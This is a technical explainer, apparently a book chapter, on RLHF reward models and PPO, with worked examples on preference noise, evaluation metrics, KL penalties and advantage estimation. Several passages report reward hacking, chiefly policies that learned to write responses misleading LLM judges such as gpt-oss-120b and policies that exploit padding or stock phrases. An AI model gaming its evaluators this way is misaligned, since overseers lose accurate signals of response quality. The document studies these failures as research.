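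*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives examples of later reward models with 350 million to 70 billion parameters and notes that larger ones generally perform better on new text. But when Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average, 84.1, while the best conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.5. Skywork's careful selection of comparisons may explain much of that lead.

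### Noise and ties

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each response has a single level of quality, regardless of which response it is compared with. It also assumes that everyone judges by that same quality, and that people make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality between two responses grows. These assumptions are convenient, but few people would defend them as an account of how people judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not as a claim that human values are single numbers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula is a special case of a more general probabilistic model and holds only under specific assumptions about the distributions involved.

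The formula accounts for disagreement about close pairs, but not for labellers who press the wrong key on an obvious one. Suppose people would choose the better response 99% of the time if they paid attention, but answer at random in 10% of cases. The better response then wins about 94% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap in reward falls from 4.6 points to 2.8. The ranking is still right because random mistakes don't favour either response, but the gap understates how clear the difference is.

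Christiano and colleagues built such mistakes into the prediction. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, on the grounds that people always have some chance of error, however large the difference between two clips. Half of the random answers will happen to favour each side, so the predicted probability becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=0.9\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+0.05$$

The predicted probability of any choice can no longer fall below 5%, and the loss can't exceed $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. If a labeller picks a response that scores 6 points lower than the other, the ordinary loss is 6.0, and its gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of almost 1. Under the 10% assumption, the loss is 2.95 and the gradient's magnitude is about 0.04, so a choice that is probably a mistake hardly changes the network's scores. The drawback is that an accurate label also has little effect when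 the model has badly misjudged the pair. Neither InstructGPT's published loss nor Huang and colleagues' reproduction includes this adjustment.

Christiano and colleagues also had a use for ties. When a person marked two clips as equally good, they recorded half a win for each:

$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 when they are 2 points apart. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together. If the person could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

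InstructGPT's labellers could rank responses as equal, and were encouraged to, but the team dropped these ties before training. Without ties, the training data contains no direct evidence that two different answers can be equally good. Malik and colleagues test for this problem with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, and the colours' scores should differ less from each other than from the scores of wrong answers. If it scores "red" well above "green", PPO will train the policy to output "red" more often, making its answers less varied for no benefit.

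### Cycles and groups that disagree

Suppose people tend to prefer response $A$ to $B$ because it is more accurate, $B$ to $C$ because it is friendlier, and $C$ to $A$ because it is shorter. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because if $A$ scores above $B$ and $B$ scores above $C$, then $A$ also scores above $C$. If each preference has a two-thirds majority and each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair.

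Such a cycle can arise even if every labeller is consistent. If three groups of equal size rank the responses $ABC$, $BCA$ and $CAB$, then two-thirds of people prefer $A$ to $B$, two-thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two-thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that avoid the problem by training on the preference probabilities directly, without assuming that they come from a single score for each response.

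Disagreement between groups can distort the scores even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses in the order $ABC$ and the other 40% rank them $BCA$. A majority prefers $A$ to each of the others. But everyone prefers $B$ to $C$, so if all pairs appear equally often, $B$ wins 70% of its comparisons, $A$ wins 60% and $C$ wins 20%. Minimizing the loss makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, so $B$ gets the highest score. With $A$ at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for $B$ and −1.24 for $C$. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of labellers will choose $B$ over $A$, when 60% choose $A$.

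*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this result. When the data leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as which group a labeller belongs to, standard preference learning combines the choices using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. The outcome is not obviously bad, since in the example nobody ranks $B$ last, while 40% rank $A$ last. But developers usually haven't chosen this rule on purpose, and its result depends on which responses they sampled. Without $C$ in the data, $A$ would have scored higher than $B$.

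The rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, as the 2023 paper points out. If the 60% group falsely ranked $B$ last, $A$ would win 60% of its comparisons and $B$ only 40%, so the group would get its favourite.

Developers can give each labeller $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$ and predict their choices with $\sigma(\beta_j(r_A-r_B))$, so that labellers with a low $\beta_j$ have less influence on the scores. This helps with carelessness, but as long as $\beta_j$ is positive, the model assumes that everyone has the same ranking and differs only in how closely they follow it. Developers can instead learn separate rewards for different people or groups, but they then have to decide whose reward the policy should maximise. The method in *Distributional Preference Learning* estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range can be a sign that people disagree.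 In experiments on chatbots, this method significantly reduced the policy's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

Even when labellers agree, their labels record which response they preferred but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this leads Bradley-Terry models to learn superficial patterns. Length, for example, is much easier to detect than accuracy. Oprea and Bâra gave their reward models length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt as separate inputs. This improved prediction on HH-RLHF, but a policy trained against such a model could exploit any of these inputs that raises the score.

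### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A conventional reward model is *scalar*, meaning that it reads a response once and outputs a number. A *generative* reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It typically reads the prompt and two responses, writes a judgement, and picks one of them. Writing lets the model check a calculation or go through a list of requirements, and developers can read what it wrote. Generating this text also takes far more computation than outputting a number.

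Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, designed a 14-billion-parameter model to reflect only when necessary. The model first gives a verdict as a single token. The ratio between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts measures its confidence, which predicted well whether the verdict was right. If confidence is low, the model writes a short reflection and then gives a final verdict. During training, the researchers showed it every pair twice, once after each possible first verdict, so that it would learn to correct a wrong verdict as well as confirm a right one.

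The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three benchmarks of paired responses.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 93.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 76.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Generative | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 78.7 |
| CAMEL, one token only | Generative | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
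| CAMEL, reflecting when unsure | Generative | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, always reflecting | Generative | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Reflection helped most on RM-Bench, where it added 9.4 points, and least on RewardBench, where the scalar models were already above 90% and stayed ahead. Only part of CAMEL's lead comes from reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning without showing it both first verdicts. That version averaged 79.2 without reflection and 82.7 with it, so showing it both verdicts added little to the final average. The scalar models in the table also start from older model families, and the comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a much stronger successor to the Skywork model shown.

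Results from 2025 were similarly mixed. In Malik and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored well above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge, which averaged 79.5, but on mathematics Gemini got 89.8% right and the Skywork model 77.6%. *Think Twice* (2025) found that generative reward models did not consistently beat scalar ones, and that small reasoning models did worse than even the weaker scalar models. The paper's own model, which reasons in two turns, did well on all three benchmarks. Reasoning seems most useful when answers need checking step by step and the judge is capable enough to check them.

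The compute needed to run the reward model is easy to underestimate, because the model has to judge every rollout. One 32-billion-parameter generative model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison generated about 900 tokens per judgement on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. Huang and colleagues' PPO runs produced a million summaries of at most 53 tokens each. At 900 tokens per judgement, the reward model would generate about 17 times as much text as the policy.

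Verdicts on pairs also don't give the policy a reward for each response, and comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead had judges rate one response at a time from 0 to 9. They used the sum of the possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the judge assigned to it, so the reward could fall between whole numbers. Even so, running the reasoning judges took four machines with eight processors each, as many as training the policy.

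Their experiment tested the judges in actual policy training, with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human labellers. The researchers trained some judges to give a rating immediately and others to reason first. Both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed test set, but they led to very different results in policy training. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges kept earning higher ratings from those judges while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high ratings from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by learning to write responses that misled gpt-oss-120b and other language-model judges, so a high rating from gpt-oss-120b was poor evidence of a good response.

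The experiment does not directly compare reasoning judges with the standard method, a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons, because its non-reasoning judges learned to reproduce ratings. It would also be hard to repeat with human labellers, because the reasoning judges needed to train on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its ratings, and people rarely write more than a sentence or two about why they chose a response.

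## Testing the reward model before using it

As the last experiment showed, training a policy is the most informative test of a reward model. It also takes the most compute, so developers usually start with tests that need less.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually start by measuring how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person chose, using comparisons kept out of training. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Labellers disagree with each other, which keeps the best possible accuracy well below 100%, so a surprisingly high result is suspicious too. One possible cause is splitting the comparisons at random, which can put the same response from an InstructGPT-style ranking in both the training set and the test set. Splitting by prompt avoids this.

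Huang and colleagues tested their reward models on the comparisons OpenAI had set aside for validation. The percentages in the table are averages over training runs with different random seeds.

| Test | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation comparisons of Reddit summaries | 62.8 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| Batch 11 only | 50.8 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Batch 13 only | 77.1 | 70.8 | 74.5 |
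| Summaries of news articles | 62.7 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40 | 72.6 | 76.7 |

Measuring differences as small as those in the first row takes many comparisons. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent comparisons is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 69% accuracy and 500 comparisons, two standard errors are about 4 percentage points. Telling 66.9% from 68.9% on separate samples would take roughly 4,400 comparisons per model. Scoring the same comparisons with both models reduces that number, because the two models tend to get the same hard pairs wrong.

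Overall accuracy can also hide complete failure on part of the data. The smallest model did no better than chance on batch 11, but it beat both larger models on batch 13. OpenAI did not document these batches in enough detail for outsiders to explain why. A team with its own data can report accuracy separately for each prompt source, labelling contractor and pair of models compared. The breakdown by model pair matters here because the validation set contains 241 different pairings and the training set only 47. The results on news articles are more encouraging, because the reward models lost almost no accuracy there despite having trained only on Reddit posts.

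It also helps to break accuracy down by the labeller's stated confidence, which OpenAI recorded on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest model's accuracy was 76.5% at level 9 and 58.1% at level 6, as expected if close calls are harder. But it was 79.5% at level 1, which Huang and colleagues could not explain. The scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, since accuracy is lowest at 4 and 6 and there are no results for level 5, where a labeller would have had no preference. If so, the reward model is most accurate at both ends of the scale, where labellers were surest.

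A low score may also be due to the dataset. Oprea and Bâra tried ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. With text alone, none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as an outside judge to check that the reward models had not overfitted to this dataset. The smallest model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, although it agreed with the human labellers 63% of the time. GPT-3.5 has biases of its own, so low agreement is only a reason to investigate. In this case there was a problem, because two of the policies trained at that size earned high rewards for summaries that GPT-3.5 rarely preferred to the human-written ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-3.5 was the judge in both comparisons.

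### Calibration

Accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Bai and colleagues checked this by plotting accuracy against the score gap and comparing it with the curve that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. When Huang and colleagues did the same, accuracy rose with the gap but did not follow the curve, probably because the validation data was so varied.

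A common summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developers sort the predictions into bins, take the difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of pairs $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{predicted}_b-\text{actual}_b\big|$$

Suppose people choose the higher-scoring response in 65% of 600 pairs with a score gap of 1 point, and in 80% of 400 pairs with a gap of 3 points. The formula predicts 73% and 95%, so the ECE is about 0.11. Dividing every score by 2 changes the predictions to 62% and 82% and reduces the ECE to about 0.02. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking doesn't change. This kind of overconfidence is therefore easy to correct, but the developers then need to adjust the strength of the KL penalty to match the smaller scores.

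A low ECE isn't enough by itself, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair is useless but can be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises that model.

Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), training only on which response won, instead of on the proportion of annotators who chose each response, moderately improved accuracy but tended to worsen calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect.

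### Pairs that differ in one respect

The rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to study people's tastes can also test a reward model. Developers take a few hundred responses, write a padded version of each that adds no information, and score both versions. They then have people judge a sample of the same pairs. In the earlier study, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time, so a reward model that scores it higher in 60% of pairs would push the policy towards padding. The size of the difference also matters. If padding raises the score by 0.1 points and a factual error lowers it by 3, padding is a minor problem unless the policy can keep adding more of it.

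An easier check is to correlate response length with score, as Oprea and Bâra did, but a correlation can't show whether the score depends on the length itself or on the extra content.

Some of the test pairs should differ only in ways that do not matter, such as the order of items in a shopping list. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) splits accuracy into *discriminative ability*, which is whether a reward model ranks responses correctly when one is better, and *specificity*, which is whether it treats equally good responses as equal. Ordinary test sets contain almost no ties, so they measure only discriminative ability. A reward model can have perfect accuracy on such a test and still give equally good responses different scores.

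RewardBench 2 tests for this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues report that the model with the highest overall average, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 81.2 on these questions, while a 70-billion-parameter judge with a lower overall average scored 90.6.

### Why old pairs can mislead

Held-out comparisons normally contain the same kinds of text as the training data, but during PPO the reward model scores text from the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference by training five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback and from the policy they were about to train. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the preferences in place of humans. The reward model trained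 only on UltraFeedback responses was right on 76.2% of new UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses was right on 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's.

Unfamiliar text is one likely reason for the drop. Another is that two responses from the same model tend to be more alike than two from different models, which makes the better one harder to pick out.

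Policy training then makes rare errors common. Suppose 1% of responses contain a stock phrase, and the reward model scores those responses 5 points too high. Only about 2% of random pairs of responses include the phrase, so the error lowers measured accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. But a policy trained against this reward model can learn to put the phrase in every response.

Having people compare new responses from the starting policy fixes the first part of the problem. They can also compare the highest-scoring responses out of many samples to give some idea of what will happen later in training, since training will make that kind of response more common.

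Where an answer key exists, developers can also check the reward throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 samples per run. The paper's judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074 on the changing policy's answers, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward from the paper's judge never rose above the policy's true accuracy. Human preferences have no answer key, so developers need new labels to run an equivalent check.

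### Best-of-n and a short training run

Best-of-n sampling tests the reward model on the policy's own text without any training. For each prompt, the developers sample, say, 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. People then compare it with another response picked at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If the scores carry no information, people will choose the top-scoring response about half the time. With 400 judgements, they can choose it about 55% of the time by chance, so a useful reward model should do clearly better.

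Selecting the best of 16 responses is a mild test of the reward model because it can make any response at most 16 times as likely as before. PPO has no such fixed limit and can make a very rare kind of response the usual one.

A short PPO run resembles full training more closely. In Huang and colleagues' setup, 5% of a full run would be 50,000 episodes, or about 100 batches. People then compare responses from the partly trained policy with responses from the starting model. The short run should use the prompts, KL penalty and starting model planned for the full run, because results can depend on all three. A good result does not rule out a decline later in training, when the policy has moved further from its starting point.

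### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

The evidence for these tests depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven standard tests. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the results, though these were benchmark results and not human judgements.

The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker for PPO. The same team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting each policy from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similar ones, about as good as a policy trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on the nine tests. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the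 policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, even if it ranked near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a leading reward model rather than downloading the model itself. They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their results would not show a policy getting worse later in training.

Other benchmarks had the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch the "proxy gap" and reports that scores on its own benchmark correlate more closely with both best-of-n and PPO results. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of a generative reward model's verdicts was a poor predictor of policy quality. A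 score that also checked the reasoning behind each verdict had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3 data. The teams that developed these two new measures also ran the tests, and other teams still need to check the results.

The link is weak partly because accuracy counts every error equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simplified policy, that some errors have almost no effect, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never produces, or a wrong score that is still below the policy's average. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because otherwise the policy may settle on it and take a very long time to find a better one. In experiments with three families of language models, versions of accuracy that accounted for these differences between errors usually correlated better with the trained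 policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Razin and colleagues give another reason, which is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's responses to one prompt. They prove that when the average variance is low, reward rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

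They then tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of their five reward models, and with a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave responses very similar scores. All six had the same overall scale. The sixth had a variance of 0.11, while the others ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy does harm, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be perfectly accurate and to improve the policy slowly.

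Combining variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone. A separate experiment with four public reward models shows why both are needed. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training against it raised its own scores the most, but the true reward did not rise to match.

### The same ranking with different spreads

Suppose a narrow reward model scores three responses to a prompt 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and a wide one scores them 0, 1 and 2. Both models rank the responses the same way, so they get the same accuracy and best-of-n results. A calibration test can distinguish them because the narrow model predicts that people will choose the third response over the first 50.5% of the time, while the wide model predicts 88%.

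Many training algorithms subtract the average score for the prompt from each response's score. Some then divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as the usual form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO, does.

| Response | Narrow: score minus mean | Narrow: after dividing | Wide: score minus mean | Wide: after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
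| Worst | −0.01 | −1.22 | −1 | −1.22 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best | +0.01 | +1.22 | +1 | +1.22 |

Without the division, the wide model's push on the policy is 100 times as strong. The spread also affects where training ends up. For a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the three responses start out equally likely and $\beta=0.05$, the value that both Huang's and Malik's teams used. Training against the narrow reward model raises the probability of the best response to 40% and lowers that of the worst to 27%. Training against the wide reward model puts almost all the probability on the best response.

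With the division, the two models would produce identical updates if their scores were exact, but real scores also respond to irrelevant details of wording. Suppose these details shift each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The wide model still ranks the best response above the worst almost every time, while the narrow model does so only 61% of the time. The division makes the updates equally large, so training with the narrow model mostly amplifies noise. Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 100 also amplifies the noise, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results.

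Research on GRPO supports this distinction between reliable and noisy scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the reward variance for a prompt doubles the minimum error in the normalised update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used Bradley-Terry rewards and got better and more varied responses after removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that this division sped up training on mathematics problems, most consistently in the middle of a run, but those rewards came from checking answers and contained little noise.

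Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a related example with judges that check responses against written criteria. Their 8-billion-parameter judge wrote a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, while their 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave the probability that the response met it. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of general prompts, the larger judge was slightly more accurate, at 88.8% compared with 87.5%. But when the researchers trained a policy on science questions, its score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the smaller judge and only to 0.594 with the larger one. Probabilities can separate responses that would get the same verdicts, which may have helped. But the smaller judge also matched GPT-4o much better on science questions, so the experiment does not show how much the use of probabilities contributed.

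### Readings that should stop a run

There are no agreed pass marks for these tests. A mediocre rank on a public benchmark is a poor reason to cancel a run, given how little it said about PPO results in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Any of the following is a good reason to fix the reward model first:

- On 400 or so new comparisons of the starting policy's responses, accuracy is below about 55%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. If only one group of prompts fails, the developers can leave that group out of the run.
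- Accuracy does not rise with the score gap. The responses with the highest scores are then no more likely to be good, and PPO will move towards them anyway.
- The reward model usually scores padded, flattering or heavily formatted rewrites above the originals, and people usually choose the originals.
- People choose the best of 16 responses no more often than a random one.
- Scores for different responses to a prompt vary no more than repeated scores for the same response. *Thomson* (2026) describes a screen of this kind for language-model judges, and notes that passing it does not show that the scores match experts' preferences. A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the developers can rescore light paraphrases instead.
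- In the short run, the reward goes up but people do not prefer the new responses to the old ones. More training against the same reward model is unlikely to help.

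## Scoring fresh samples and updating the policy with PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games. Liu and colleagues say it became the dominant method in early large-scale RLHF because it could use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts.

PPO can update the policy several times on each batch of scored responses before discarding it and sampling a new one. In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues made four updates on each batch of 512 responses, so a run of a million responses took about 7,800 updates.

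### The four networks

| Network | What it does | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Value function | Predicts, before each token, the total reward still to come | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores the finished response | No |
| Reference model | Gives the probability of each token under the starting policy | No |

Many papers call the policy the *actor* and the value function the *critic*. The value function usually has the same structure as the reward model, but the reward model scores a complete response, while the value function estimates how well an unfinished one will turn out.

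The two networks that PPO updates take up most of the memory. In a common setup, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, while a frozen one needs only 2. The difference is mostly due to storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the trained pair needs 224 gigabytes and the frozen pair 28. The total of 252 gigabytes is more than three 80-gigabyte processors can hold, even without counting the memory for the text being processed.

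Making the value function a small extra output layer on the policy saves memory, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says many RLHF systems do this. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenRLHF*, which describes their open-source training software, that merging the value function with the policy can reduce performance. Merging them also rules out the recommended practice of starting the value function from the reward model's weights. Their software can instead spread the four networks over different processors.

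Generating the responses takes most of the time because the policy produces them one token at a time, while the other networks can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. In one profile of a 7-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of the training time. When they timed their own software, which uses a faster text generator, a batch of 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds on 16 processors. Generation took 56% of that time, the updates 36%, and computing scores and probabilities 7%.

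### From one score to a reward for every token

PPO maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm compares how likely the response is under the policy and under the reference model. Its average over responses from the policy is the KL divergence between the two models, so people call this a KL penalty.

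Ziegler and colleagues used this form in 2019 and gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and it encourages variety. In their style tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Call the term for token $t$ its log-ratio:

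$$\ell_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $t$. The software can now charge each token for its own share of the penalty. The reward model's score goes to the last token, $T$:

$$R_t=\begin{cases}-\beta\,\ell_t & t<T\\ r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_t & t=T\end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy writes a four-token response whose last token is the end marker. The reward model scores the response 2.0, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

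| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference model | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| KL part of the reward | −0.020 | +0.005 | −0.030 | −0.005 |
| Reward model's score | – | – | – | 2.0 |
| Reward $R_t$ | −0.020 | 0.005 | −0.030 | 1.995 |

A log-ratio of 0.4 means the first token is about 1.49 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The second token is slightly less likely under the policy, so it receives a small bonus. The log-ratios for a single response can sum to a negative number, but the average of these sums over many responses from the policy cannot fall below zero unless the sampling or the arithmetic is wrong.

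The log-ratios in the example sum to 1.0, so the total penalty is 0.05 and the rewards sum to 1.95. The sign is easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues' blog post on Ziegler's code omits the minus sign in a numerical example of this step, and software written that way would reward the policy for drifting.

The software computes these rewards once, when it collects the batch, and keeps them fixed during the updates (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). The penalty therefore stays the same until the next batch, even though each update changes the policy.

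When training has several rounds, the developers can replace the reference model between rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a setup in which the reference is the supervised model in the first round and the previous round's trained policy in each later round. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves within a round, but not over the whole project.

### Estimating the advantage of each token

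The reward of 1.995 comes at the last token, but the earlier tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore needs each token's *advantage*, which is how much better the token turned out than the policy's expected result at that point. Training makes a token more likely in its context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Using an advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward, greatly reduces noise without changing the average update. If every response to a prompt scores between 5 and 7, raw rewards push up the probability of every token, even in the poor responses. These pushes mostly cancel out over a large sample because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, but a real batch has only a few responses per prompt, too few for them to cancel reliably.

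The value function supplies the expectation. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before the policy chooses token $t$. After the policy has chosen the token, there is a reward $R_t$ and a new prediction $V_{t+1}$, so the surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. In RLHF it is normally 1, because every response ends and there is no reason to value its last token less than its first. No reward follows the final token, so $V_{T+1}=0$.

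*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) combines the surprise at a token with the surprises after it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced it to teach simulated robots to walk and to stand up:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight of later surprises declines. Software computes the sum from the end of the response backwards, using $A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$. Suppose that in the example the value function's predictions are 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.5, and that $\lambda=0.95$:

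$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_4&=1.995+0-1.5=0.495, & A_4&=0.495\\
\delta_3&=-0.030+1.5-1.1=0.370, & A_3&=0.370+0.95\times0.495=0.840\\
\delta_2&=0.005+1.1-1.2=-0.095, & A_2&=-0.095+0.95\times0.840=0.703\\
\delta_1&=-0.020+1.2-1.0=0.180, & A_1&=0.180+0.95\times0.703=0.848
\end{aligned}$$

All four advantages are positive because the response did better than the value function predicted at every point. The second token is the interesting one. The prediction fell from 1.2 to 1.1 when the policy chose it, which suggests a slight mistake, but the good ending outweighs this. Other settings of $\lambda$ would treat the token differently:

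| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

With $\lambda=0$, the advantage depends entirely on the value function's estimate for one step, and training would make the second token less likely. If that estimate is wrong, more data will not correct the update. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the reward the response collected from that point on, minus the prediction. This is right on average however bad the value function is, but it is noisy because a token gets credit or blame for everything that happened after it. Values in between accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Schulman and colleagues found in 2015 that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, probably because lowering $\lambda$ introduces far less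 bias than lowering $\gamma$ does when the value function is reasonably accurate.

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the length of the response. At 0.95, a surprise 50 tokens later still counts for about 8%, which is enough for a short summary, but one 200 tokens later counts for less than 0.01%. In a long response, the final score therefore affects the opening almost entirely through the value function, which has to learn over many batches which openings lead to high scores. A $\lambda$ that works for summaries may be a poor choice for answers several pages long.

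### The clipped update

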